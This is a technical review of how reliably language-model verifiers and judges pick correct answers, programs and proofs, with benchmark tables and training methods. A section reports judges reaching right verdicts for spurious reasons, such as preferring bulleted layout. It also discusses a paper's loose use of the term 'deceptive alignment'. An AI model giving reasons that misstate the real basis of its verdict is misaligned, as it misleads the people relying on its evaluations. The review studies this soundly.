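When a verifier accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is correct grow by a factor of TPR/FPR, the verifier's true positive rate divided by its false positive rate. Suppose a generator is right half the time and the verifier accepts 95% of correct answers. If the verifier rejects 68% of wrong answers, 75% of the answers it accepts are correct. If it rejects only 17% of wrong answers, 53% of the answers it accepts are correct.

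Zhou and colleagues measured this gain with 64 samples per problem. With GPT-4o as the verifier, weak to medium generators gained the most, because they produced enough correct answers and their errors were easy to spot. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B started 10.3 percentage points behind Gemma2-27B and ended 2.5 points behind after filtering. Across whole domains, verification usually closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger generator.

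The gain shrank to 0.1 (10 percentage points) or less on very hard problems, on very easy ones, and with strong generators. In these cases, GPT-4o was hardly more useful than Qwen2.5-7B. Both verifiers already recognized correct answers on easy problems, and both missed most of the errors from strong generators. On language reasoning questions answered by the strongest generator, Qwen2.5-7B caught more wrong answers than GPT-4o, although GPT-4o was still slightly better overall.

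#### More samples do not solve the problem

*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) measured how much of the benefit of extra samples a trained 7B verifier could capture on hard geometry problems:

| Samples | At least one correct (%) | Correct after selection with the verifier (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.9 | 35.9 |
| 4 | 55.4 | 46.2 |
| 16 | 79.4 | 53.4 |

On about a quarter of the problems, the 16 samples included a correct answer, but a wrong one was chosen. A stronger generator, Qwen3-8B, raised overall accuracy. However, increasing its samples from 8 to 16 produced a correct answer on 5.8% more problems but raised the accuracy of the final choice by only 1.9 points.

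Asking the verifier several times has a similar limit. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) analyses systems that return an answer only if every check accepts it. Repeated checks don't catch wrong answers that the verifier accepts every time. If half the answers are correct and always pass, and the verifier also accepts the same fifth of the wrong ones every time, no number of checks can raise the accuracy of the accepted answers above 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 83%. Using different judges helps less than their number suggests because they miss some of the same errors. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, cites a finding that nine frontier judges provided about as much information as two independent votes.

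#### A strong checker with weak generators

Selection can still work well when the verifier is much stronger than the generator. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) drew four answers per problem from models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and had gpt-oss-120b, a much larger OpenAI reasoning model, choose one of the answers. The usual alternative is to take the majority answer.

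They first worked out how reliable a verdict must be to overrule a vote. On GSM8K, an answer with three of the four votes was correct 77.8% of the time, and an answer with one vote was correct 9.7% of the time. A verifier should therefore overrule the majority only if the ratio of its true positive rate to its false positive rate (TPR/FPR) is above about 32. When the generators checked their own answers, the ratio was only 1.6, and acting on their verdicts lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. The ratio for gpt-oss-120b was 47.5.

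The strong checker also rejected a larger share of correct answers as problems got harder. Agrawal and colleagues required it to quote the facts and conditions behind each solution before accepting it. Under that format, it accepted 86.7% of correct answers on GSM8K, 60.8% on MATH-500 and 25.0% on JEEBench, which uses questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. It accepted at most 5.2% of wrong answers on each benchmark.

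Much of that loss was avoidable. When the same model could reason freely and name the best answer, it recovered 71% of the possible improvement over majority voting on JEEBench, compared with 20% under the strict format. The checker had helped screen half of the problems, which may have favoured it, but the methods ranked the same on the other half. With larger generators, better selection could add little. On GSM8K, a perfect choice among their four answers would have beaten the majority vote by only 2.1 points.

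### Do 2026 verifiers make the same errors?

The verifiers in Zhou and colleagues' study date from 2024 and 2025. Both trends also held for the larger Qwen3-235B and under two other prompts. Two Qwen3 models that reason at length before giving a verdict still rejected more correct answers on hard problems and missed more errors from strong generators, though the second trend was milder. The reasoning models also caught more wrong answers as problems became easier, which the ordinary models had not done consistently.

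No one appears to have repeated the full grid of generators and verifiers with 2026 models, but several studies cover parts of it. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested verifiers on 888 undergraduate- and doctoral-level proofs that models had written and mathematicians had marked as valid or invalid.

| Verifier | TPR (%) | TNR (%) | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 78.9 | 73.3 | 0.52 |
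| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 0.34 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2 | 38.7 | 0.34 |

All five models did better than chance, but three accepted more than half of the invalid proofs. The models would do better on typical proofs, because Kong and colleagues selected proofs on which another verifier had given inconsistent verdicts.

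Difficulty affected the models differently. Kong and colleagues counted a verdict as right only if its reasoning also agreed with the experts'. By that standard, GPT-5.5 accepted 78.9% of valid proofs in the full set but 53.3% in a subset of 91 proofs from doctoral qualifying exams. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted a slightly higher share in the subset than in the full set.

The cause of false rejections also seems to have changed. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, and in 94 of them it was too strict, for instance by treating a conventional omission as an error. A proof has no final value for the verifier to compare with its own. Better provers caught more invalid proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78 across 11 models) but tended to accept fewer valid ones.

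More capable verifiers still did better on olympiad proofs. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi et al., 2026) reports balanced accuracies from 76.6% for the small Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nearly all of the small models' extra mistakes came from accepting flawed proofs. But the prompt mattered more than the choice of model. A prompt that demanded strict step-by-step checking made models reject many correct proofs and lowered GPT-5.2's score by up to 27.3 points.

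Some verifiers are more likely to reject a correct answer than to accept a wrong one. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra, on writing programs that check whether an AI agent has completed its task. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of failures but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of successes. A program that checks for only one form of success will reject other valid ones.

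A verifier can reject fewer valid proofs by accepting more invalid ones, so a fair comparison holds one of these error rates fixed. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) limited the share of valid proofs a verifier may reject. With that limit set at 5% on Putnam1000, gpt-oss-120b with a single verdict per proof could comply only by accepting every proof, so it caught no invalid ones. Voting over repeated verdicts caught 38.4% of the invalid proofs at the same limit, and a method that also validates the reported errors caught 70.4%.

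## How much does reasoning before the verdict help?

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out their reasoning at length before they answer. On JudgeBench, where GPT-4o scored 56.6% with its better prompt, early reasoning models scored above 70%, and one reasoning judge reached 88.3% in 2026. They gained most on problems that a judge can work out and least on questions that depend on knowing a fact. They also often reach correct verdicts through incorrect reasoning.

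### Reasoning models on the JudgeBench pairs

Tan and colleagues ran several reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1, on the original 350 pairs. They used the Arena-Hard prompt and scored each pair in both orders. The first row shows GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, for comparison.

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
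| GPT-4o | 50.7 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| o1-preview | 66.2 | 79.6 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 75.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0 | 69.4 | 83.9 | 83.3 | 70.6 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 62.3 | 86.7 | 85.7 | 92.9 | 76.6 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 80.9 |

The three o3-mini rows give the cleanest evidence because they differ only in the effort setting, which controls how long the model works on a problem. Moving from low to high effort added 10 points overall, with gains of 20 points on logic puzzles and 17 on code, but only four or five on mathematics and knowledge. Assuming a judge guesses whenever it doesn't find the decisive error, o3-mini found the error in 41% of pairs at low effort and 62% at high effort.

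The perfect score on coding comes from only 42 pairs, so the judge may still make occasional errors. A judge with a true accuracy of 93% would get all 42 right about one time in twenty.

Of the 67 pairs that o3-mini still missed at high effort, 50 were knowledge questions. Wrong labels explain some of these misses, since Land and Bikel flagged 14% of the knowledge items they examined. But even if every flagged label were wrong, a perfect judge would score 86% on these questions, well above o3-mini's 67.5%.

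A different model may contain more of the facts. Xu and colleagues tested the full version of o1 on the same pairs, and it scored 78.6% on knowledge and 83.7% overall. In their test, o3-mini scored 66.2% on knowledge.

However, scores for single categories call for some caution. When Xu and colleagues used a version of the Arena-Hard prompt that does not allow ties, DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.9% overall, within two points of the figure in the table. But its knowledge score was 71.4% instead of 59.1%, and its coding score was 71.4% instead of 92.9%.

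Xu and colleagues also rescored three parts of Preference Proxy Evaluations, counting a pair as correct only if the judge was right with the responses in both orders. Replacing GPT-4o with o1 as the judge raised the score from 61% to 95% on competition mathematics and from 47% to 71% on graduate-level science, but only from 44% to 53% on the short programming tasks of MBPP-Plus. High scores on JudgeBench's coding pairs therefore do not carry over to all code.

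### Judging programs without running them

CodeJudgeBench is a larger test on code, where guessing scores 50%. Jiang and colleagues used it to compare 26 judges. The table shows some of these judges' average scores across the benchmark's three tasks.

| Judge | Type | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | reasoning model | 82.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | reasoning model | 79.9 |
| QwQ-32B | reasoning model | 76.4 |
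| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | reasoning model | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | reasoning model | 65.6 |
| RM-R1-32B | reasoning model fine-tuned as a judge | 62.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | ordinary model | 59.1 |
| Prometheus-14B | fine-tuned judge | 57.0 |
| Self-Taught-70B | fine-tuned judge | 56.4 |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | fine-tuned judge | 56.0 |

Every judge without long reasoning scored below 60%. Qwen3-8B beat two fine-tuned judges almost nine times its size by about nine points. Its lead was much smaller in judging unit tests, with 54.1% against 51.7% for Self-Taught-70B.

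The comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the reasoning models are mostly newer and better at programming. It does show that further training as a judge can make a model worse at judging code. RM-R1-32B, which was trained from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, scored five points lower than that model. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the data used to train judges contains too little code and too many general preferences.

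Reasoning judges' accuracy also varied widely with which model wrote the programs. In one comparison, 12 judges, 11 of them reasoning models, averaged 79.5% accuracy on newly written code from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 62.1% on newly written code from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a judge, scored 90.5% on Claude's programs and 72.9% on its own. Part of the gap may come from the choice of problems, because each model's set contains only problems that it sometimes fails, and a stronger model fails on harder ones.

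The difference matters more when a judge chooses among several programs. Jiang and colleagues sampled five programs per problem and counted a success only if the judge preferred a correct program to every incorrect one. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 81.9% of the time when judging programs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 42.5% of the time when judging programs it had written itself.

### How reinforcement learning trains a reasoning judge

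Judging suits reinforcement learning because a verdict on a labelled pair is easy to check. Nobody has to write model reasoning for the judge to imitate. J4R, the 7-billion-parameter judge that Xu and colleagues built, learned in this way:

1. Several models answer questions from MATH and from ReClor, a test of logical reading, and the known solutions show which answers are correct.
2. Each correct answer goes into a pair with an incorrect answer to the same question, which gives about 10,000 pairs.
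3. The judge sees each pair in both orders and writes 16 critiques for each order, every one ending in a verdict.
4. A right verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0. Correct formatting adds half a point, and bad formatting subtracts half a point.
5. The training algorithm makes the judgments that scored above average more likely and the others less likely.

The reward ignores the critique. Whatever reasoning came before a right verdict becomes more likely, whether or not it was sound.

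Step 5 also discourages judges from choosing by position. Ordinary GRPO would treat each order as a separate question and compare only the 16 judgments within it. A judge that always picks the first answer would then be right all 16 times in one order and wrong all 16 times in the other. The rewards within each order would be equal, so the judge would learn nothing from them.

J4R's version adds a comparison across both orders. A judgment with reward R gets the advantage

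A = (R − mean of all 32) / (standard deviation of all 32) + (R − mean of its own 16) / (standard deviation of its own 16)

The advantage sets how strongly training reinforces the judgment. For the judge that always picks the first answer, the second term is zero, but the first is +1 for every right verdict and −1 for every wrong one, so training now penalizes the habit when it leads to a wrong verdict. A judge with a milder bias might be right 14 times out of 16 when the correct answer comes first and 6 times out of 16 when it comes second. A right verdict then gets an advantage of 1.15 in the first case and 2.07 in the second.

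Xu and colleagues trained the same starting judge, CompassJudger-7B, in several ways. The first two columns of figures show their JudgeBench results. The other two can be calculated from the first two because the judge could not call a tie.

| Training | Right in both orders (%) | Same verdict in both orders (%) | Wrong in both orders (%) | Single-order accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 68.9 | 19.7 | 64.7 |
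| Imitating judgments by Llama 3.1 70B | 42.9 | 62.9 | 20.0 | 61.4 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 52.0 | 73.4 | 21.4 | 65.3 |
| J4R | 56.9 | 81.1 | 24.3 | 66.3 |

J4R raised the headline score by 7.7 points but single-order accuracy by only 1.6 points. The training mainly made the judge more consistent, and only slightly better at telling which answer was correct. The share of pairs on which it chose the wrong answer in both orders rose by almost five points. Users can take contradictory verdicts as a sign that a judge is unsure, but after this training the judge made some of its errors consistently, without that sign.

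Asking the trained judge, J4R, repeatedly helped more than long reasoning did. A majority vote over 30 J4R judgments scored 64.9% on JudgeBench, compared with 54.3% for RM-R1-32B. Those 30 judgments take roughly as much computation as one from RM-R1-32B, because J4R is much smaller and writes about 270 tokens per judgment, while RM-R1-32B writes about 1,800.

#### A small judge for code

Unit tests can provide the labels instead of known answers. In *JURIST*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used such tests to train a 1.7-billion-parameter judge that reads two programs, writes out its reasoning and picks one. A right choice scores 1, a wrong choice 0.5 and a badly formatted reply 0. The tests are available only during training, so the finished judge compares programs without them.

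The older problems in the training data are easier than the problems the judge will face, and weaker models wrote the programs. Qin and colleagues therefore kept a small second set of newer problems with programs by stronger models. In training, they gave more weight to older examples that the judge could still learn from, provided that learning from them reduced errors on the second set. Over ten runs, this weighting raised accuracy on hard problems from 69.0% to 71.6%. Adding the second set directly to the training data did not help.

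In the main test, DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, a far larger model than JURIST, wrote four programs for each of 131 contest problems. JURIST compared the programs in pairs over up to eight rounds and chose the one with the most votes. On problems with both working and failing programs, it chose a working one 90.2% of the time, compared with 53.2% for a random choice.

On the hard problems, JURIST and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored 73.8%, and JURIST cost 463 times less. The tie is weak evidence about which is the better judge, because on some problems none of the four programs worked. Even a perfect selector would have solved only one more problem, for a score of 75.4%.

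The trained judge gained little from writing out its reasoning. When it gave only a verdict, its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 83.2% overall and from 73.8% to 70.5% on hard problems, a difference of two problems each time. The untrained model wrote almost five times as much per judgment but averaged 79.9%. Most of JURIST's improvement therefore came from training, and longer reasoning did not guarantee a better verdict.

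### The highest scores in 2026

Several judges have passed 80% on JudgeBench. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a judge from the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the judge scored 82.0%. They list an earlier judge, GRAM-R², at 81.0%, but that figure is a plain average of its four category scores. Weighting the categories by their number of pairs, as they did for their own judge, gives about 84.9%.

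GRAM-R² also shows that a reward model can do well on knowledge questions. It was trained on more than a million preference and reasoning examples, and it scored 90.9% on knowledge but only 61.9% on coding. Knowledge was its strongest category and coding its weakest, the reverse of o3-mini.

Raj and colleagues describe a 26-billion-parameter judge that reasons about both answers, gives each a helpfulness score and then ranks them. They trained it on preference pairs in Hindi, Telugu, Tamil and Malayalam, with labels from another model. The judge scored 88.3% when it had enough room to finish its replies. On RM-Bench it scored 90.8%, compared with 87.3% for a 235-billion-parameter judge, and most of its lead came from the hard pairs.

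The highest of the JudgeBench scores is GPT-6 Astra's 93.1%, although Li and colleagues measured it with the more lenient single-order scoring.

Such differences in method can outweigh differences between judges. Xu and colleagues measured 54.3% for RM-R1-32B with strict two-order scoring, while *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* lists the same model at 78.8%, taken from another paper. A ranking that mixed the two sources would mean little. Tan and colleagues used the same prompt and scoring rule for GPT-4o and o3-mini, so the rise from 56.6% to 80.9% can be compared directly.

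### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that models acting as judges often reached the right verdict with a flawed critique, but almost never used invalid reasoning to reach the right answer to a problem from MATH. A judge choosing between two answers can pick the better one half the time by luck, while a math problem has so many possible wrong answers that bad reasoning will rarely produce the right one.

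This second result comes from HelpSteer3, a set of answer pairs for which human experts recorded their preferences and reasons. A critique counted as flawed if its main points did not match the experts'. Flawed critiques accompanied 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 33.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and 44.2% of those from a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem using the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One answer is kind and offers practical advice, while the other gives a clinical account of anxiety. The judge rightly prefers the kind answer, but the reason it states is the answer's bulleted list. A judge that reasons this way will also prefer a bulleted list when the advice is bad.

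#### How much of this is luck?

Guessing alone would produce many right verdicts with no good reason behind them. If a judge guesses whenever it doesn't find the decisive difference, half of its guesses are right. A judge with accuracy a then guesses wrong on a share 1 − a of the pairs and right on an equal share, so lucky guesses make up (1 − a)/a of its right verdicts.

The table compares this prediction with the rates that Lai and colleagues measured on HelpSteer3. They call a right verdict "spuriously correct" if its explanation misses the decisive points in a reference explanation.

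| Judge | Right verdicts (%) | Expected share of lucky guesses (%) | Measured share with wrong reasons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, thinking | 76.0 | 32 | 11.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 79.9 | 25 | 12.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 77.5 | 29 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 35 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, rewarded for verdicts | 75.5 | 32 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 76.3 | 31 | 29.2 |
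| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 34 | 59.0 |

Luck could explain most of the wrong reasons given by DeepSeek-V3.2 and the untrained Qwen3-14B. It can't explain those given by RRM-32B, a generative reward model that probably relies on features such as layout that often accompany the better answer. GPT-5 and Claude gave fewer wrong reasons than guessing would predict, so many of their wrong verdicts must come from disagreeing with the annotators rather than guessing.

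The seven judges' verdict accuracies are within six points of each other, but the share of right verdicts with wrong reasons varies fivefold. Lai and colleagues also found that a score combining verdicts and reasons predicted the performance of policies trained on the judges far better than accuracy did.

#### Counting the reasons a judge finds

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* measures the reasoning in more detail. Wang, Liu and colleagues split each human explanation into separate points and had the judge list its five most important reasons. Another model then matched the judge's reasons to the human points, using each reason at most once. A judge's "rationale consistency" is the average share of human points that its reasons matched.

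In one example, a user asks for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips, with the idea of playing in advance to relieve stress. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the right answer, but o3's reasoning included three of the four points humans made, while o3-mini's included none. o3 identified that the other answer omitted the game's name and exceeded the length limit. o3-mini listed as strengths the better answer's emoji and a heading that described the texts as under 100 characters.

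The best of the 19 models found only about 40% of the points that humans made. Across the whole test, o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Wang, Liu and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment", a term that usually refers to a model that behaves well in training to hide different goals. Their measure does not show such intent.

Training that rewarded only verdicts made the models' reasons worse. Qwen3-30B-A3B found 25% of the points humans made before this training and 21% afterwards. The share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Lai and colleagues saw the same effect in Qwen3-14B, which became slightly more accurate while its share of right verdicts with wrong reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%.

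#### Rewarding the reasons as well

All three papers propose giving part or all of the reward for the reasons, with slightly different rules:

- **R-Align** gives 1 point if the verdict is right and the explanation agrees with the reference, and otherwise nothing.
- ***Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*** multiplies the reward for a right verdict by a score for the reasons, which is higher when the judge lists the points that humans made first.
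- ***Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*** gives 1 point for a right verdict and a bonus if the critique matches the human one. For pairs without a human critique, a second model trained on the others predicts the bonus.

None of the rules rewards good reasons when the verdict is wrong. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge's verdicts began to contradict its reasoning.

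Rewarding judges for their reasons also improved their verdicts. On JudgeBench, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 75.7% when trained on verdicts alone and 82.0% when its reasons were also rewarded, while Qwen3-14B rose from 70.0% to 79.1%. The larger model gained 19 points on coding and 8 on knowledge. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained with the bonus rule improved from 71.3% to 73.8% on HelpSteer3.

These results have two main weaknesses. HelpSteer3 mostly tests preferences, and two people can prefer the same answer for different good reasons, so some explanations counted as wrong may be sound. Gemini 3 Pro also prepared the reference explanations for *R-Align* and checked whether each judge's explanation matched them, so its own rate of 5.6%, the lowest of any model tested, is hard to compare with the others.

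A more basic difficulty is that someone must already know the right reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* tested this on 49 critiques that people had marked as sound or flawed. GPT-5 mini classified only 49% of them correctly when it assessed them directly, but 86% when it could compare them with a human critique. Reference answers have a similar effect on ordinary judging. The remedy is therefore hardest to apply where nobody can supply a reliable explanation.

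### Does the judge solve the problem while judging?

The pattern of gains suggests that reasoning judges improve largely by solving the problem themselves. The Arena-Hard prompt includes an instruction to do this, and a reasoning model can work at enough length to do it properly. More reasoning effort produced large gains on logic puzzles and code, where careful work helps, and small gains on knowledge questions.

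If reasoning helps mainly by letting the judge solve the problem, it should help much less when there is nothing to solve. Lai and colleagues' preference tests fit this. On HelpSteer3, the thinking versions of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were about 1.5 points more accurate than the ordinary versions, while GPT-5's was 1.5 points less accurate. Thinking improved the reasons GPT-5 and Claude gave for their correct verdicts but worsened DeepSeek's.

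The kind of reasoning a question requires also matters. Xu and colleagues built ReasoningJudgeBench, a test of 1,483 pairs, in the same way as JudgeBench. o1 was right in both orders for 90.4% of the mathematics pairs but only 58.2% of those on everyday reasoning, which covers induction, causes and common sense. A judge can usually work out a mathematical answer and compare it with the responses, but its verdict on an everyday inference may depend on what it considers plausible.

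A judge does not always have to solve the whole problem. It may find a fault in one program by tracing a single input, or notice that two solutions diverge at one step and check only that step. JURIST's success at judging programs written by a much larger model is consistent with such shortcuts.

In the earlier solve-and-match model, reasoning helps by making the judge more likely to reach the right answer. If the judge lacks a fact or method it needs, more reasoning may only replace some of its guesses with definite wrong answers. This lowers its accuracy when the candidate has made the same mistake.

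J4R's consistent errors increased along with its consistent successes, which is a mild warning that reasoning can also make a judge consistently wrong. On the jaw muscle question, a judge that doesn't know the anatomy could write a long, orderly argument for the wrong answer, then repeat it when the order of the answers is swapped. Neither its score on problems it can solve nor a check for contradictions between its verdicts would reveal the error.

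## On which comparisons are judges still near chance in 2026?

In 2026, some widely used models still score near chance on requirements that other judges disagree about, as do small models on legal writing and proof grading. The strongest judges do much better than chance on legal answers, disputed requirements and mathematical proofs. GPT-6 Astra also correctly judges 93.1% of the JudgeBench pairs that GPT-4o could barely tell apart in 2024.

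Four tests show how much judges can still improve. Huang and colleagues compared answers to legal questions, and Kong and colleagues collected valid and invalid proofs at university level. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEval*, had judges decide whether an answer met a single requirement. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, had models grade olympiad proofs from 0 to 7.

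| Task | Test | Date | Chance | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better legal answer | Huang and colleagues | October 2026 | 50% | 86.9% (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| Deciding a disputed requirement | Pan and colleagues | March 2026 | 50% | 84.8% (o3) |
| Accepting or rejecting a university-level proof | Kong and colleagues | July 2026 | 50% | 76.1% (GPT-5.5) |
| Grading an olympiad proof with a marking scheme | Ospanov and colleagues | October 2026 | 0 | below 0.70 |
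| Grading an olympiad proof without one | Ospanov and colleagues | October 2026 | 0 | 0.53 |

The figures for requirements and university-level proofs are balanced accuracies, and the olympiad figures measure agreement with expert grades. The first three tests did not include GPT-6 Astra, so their best scores may be out of date.

### Requirements that judges disagree about

Developers often break a request into a checklist, called a rubric, and have a judge decide item by item whether an answer complies. Pan and colleagues wanted to know how reliable those small decisions are. They sorted the items by disagreement:

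1. Four models marked each answer against its whole checklist, and Pan and colleagues dropped every item on which all four agreed.
2. The four models judged each remaining item on its own. The 2,034 items on which they now agreed became the easy half.
3. For items still in dispute, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the four models' reasons and each gave a verdict. The 1,452 items on which these two agreed became the hard half.

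Pan and colleagues tested 18 judges, 12 of them on the hard half. The table gives balanced accuracies for eight of those 12.

| Judge | Easy half (%) | Hard half (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not tested | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o | 84.4 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | not tested | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | not tested | 72.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6 | 75.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not tested | 83.0 |
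| o3 | not tested | 84.8 |

GPT-4o scored 48.5% on single requests with several constraints and 49.5% on requirements set by a system prompt, which is no better than guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model, scored no higher overall.

Some of the labels are wrong, however. The arbitration procedure was right on 85.4% of the disputed items that people had also labelled. If the other 14.6% of labels are wrong at random, GPT-4o's true accuracy on the hard half is about 58%, still close to guessing. The same correction would lift o3 to 99%, yet o3 agreed with people on only 79.9% of disputed items. Since o3 helped set the labels, the test probably counts some of its mistakes as correct. Gemini 3 Pro has the best score of the models that did not arbitrate.

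A judge's accuracy also depends heavily on how developers run it. On a sample from both halves, GPT-4.1 scored 63.4% when it marked a whole checklist at once without reasoning, and 82.2% when it marked one item at a time and reasoned first. The choice of judge can also change an evaluation's apparent result. With whole-checklist marking and no reasoning, one model's answers met 80% of their requirements according to GPT-4o but 55% according to GPT-5.1. Marking one item at a time, with reasoning, narrowed the range across three judges to 62–74%.

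Disagreement among judges doesn't always mean an item is hard. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) examines 378 disputed checks of whether a cited source was relevant and supported a claim. A person settled each one. All eight judges did worse than usual on relevance, but three did better than usual on whether the source supported the claim. In 44% of the disputes, only one of the six models that set the original labels had dissented.

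### Legal answers, level by level

Huang and colleagues divided their 1,331 pairs, mainly from Chinese law, into five levels: knowledge (such as reciting statutes), understanding (extracting facts from documents), analysis (evidence and disputed issues), decision (predicting sentences and outcomes), and writing (drafting documents such as indictments). They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows Claude Opus 4.7 with its thinking mode on and off, and with a reference answer in the prompt.

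| Level | Pairs | Thinking on (%) | Thinking off (%) | With reference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 306 | 91.8 | 90.5 | 94.9 |
| Understanding | 228 | 81.4 | 81.6 | 90.1 |
| Analysis | 377 | 87.0 | 86.6 | 89.0 |
| Decision | 296 | 87.5 | 86.7 | 96.1 |
| Writing | 124 | 82.7 | 81.5 | 85.5 |
| Overall | 1,331 | 86.9 | 86.2 | 91.8 |

Across five models, thinking changed the overall score by only −0.9 to +1.7 points, whereas more reasoning effort had raised o3-mini's score on JudgeBench's logic puzzles by 20 points. A reference answer helped Claude much more than thinking did, especially with decisions, where there is often a definite outcome to compare.

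Only very small models were near chance overall, with 55.4% for Qwen3-0.6B and 56.2% for Llama 3.2 3B. Some larger models were also near chance on writing. LegalOne-8B, a legal model, scored 83.5% on knowledge but 54.8% on writing. Guessing on the 124 writing pairs would usually score between about 41% and 59%.

The test is probably easier than JudgeBench because a judge could gain points by favouring longer answers or a strong model's style. About 30 models wrote the answers, and strong models wrote more of the preferred answers than of the rejected ones. Preferred answers were also longer, especially in the decision pairs, where they averaged 648 units of length against 346 for rejected answers.

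### Grading proofs

Ospanov and colleagues began with correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They planted errors designed to cost a chosen number of points, which gave them 48 solutions for two experts to grade. To compare graders, they used quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for grades on a scale:

κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²/49

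Oᵢⱼ is the number of times one grader gives i points and the other gives j, and Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance. A seven-point disagreement is weighted 49 times as heavily as a one-point disagreement.

The two experts reached 0.76. Every model stayed below 0.70 when given the official solution and a marking scheme. Educational testing sometimes treats 0.70 as the minimum for automated scoring. When each model graded every solution 16 times and gave its most frequent grade, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 0.64, Gemini 3 Pro reached 0.45 and Kimi K2.5 reached 0.28. Kimi's grades were more than two points too high on average.

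Two models from 2026 graded at chance level with their reasoning mode off. Qwen3.5-9B had an agreement score of 0.02 on machine-made versions of such proofs, even with the marking scheme, and gave 3.2 points too many on average. Qwen3.5-27B scored −0.11 without the marking scheme and gave 3.4 points too few. Fine-tuning on similar proofs corrected most of this bias, but neither model's agreement rose above 0.07 without the scheme.

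#### Rejecting a proof for the right reason

Kong and colleagues' experts recorded the fatal error in each invalid proof, so the test also measures whether a judge found it. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% for reasons that matched the experts'. About a quarter of its correct rejections were therefore for the wrong reason. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected only 37.9%, but nearly all for matching reasons (35.0% of the invalid proofs). A strict judge can score well partly by objecting to harmless details in proofs that are wrong elsewhere.

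#### Research-level proofs

Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tested checkers on 21 proofs that AI systems had written for First Proof, a set of research problems. Eleven were valid and ten were not, so a checker that accepted everything would be right on 11. GPT-5.4 was right on 16 on average, where being right on an invalid proof also required locating an error. An agent that expanded each step and recorded every outside theorem it relied on was right on 18, catching all ten invalid proofs but failing to verify three valid ones.

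Those three failures came from unstated conventions. One proof treated a group as linear, meaning that matrices can represent it, because specialists in that field normally do. The general definition doesn't guarantee linearity, so the agent found a gap that an expert would not have seen.

Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when Sun only asked it to find flaws or gaps. The proofs and expert comments were public, so they may have been in its training data. Twenty-one proofs are also too few to rank the models.

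#### Proofs that judges handle well

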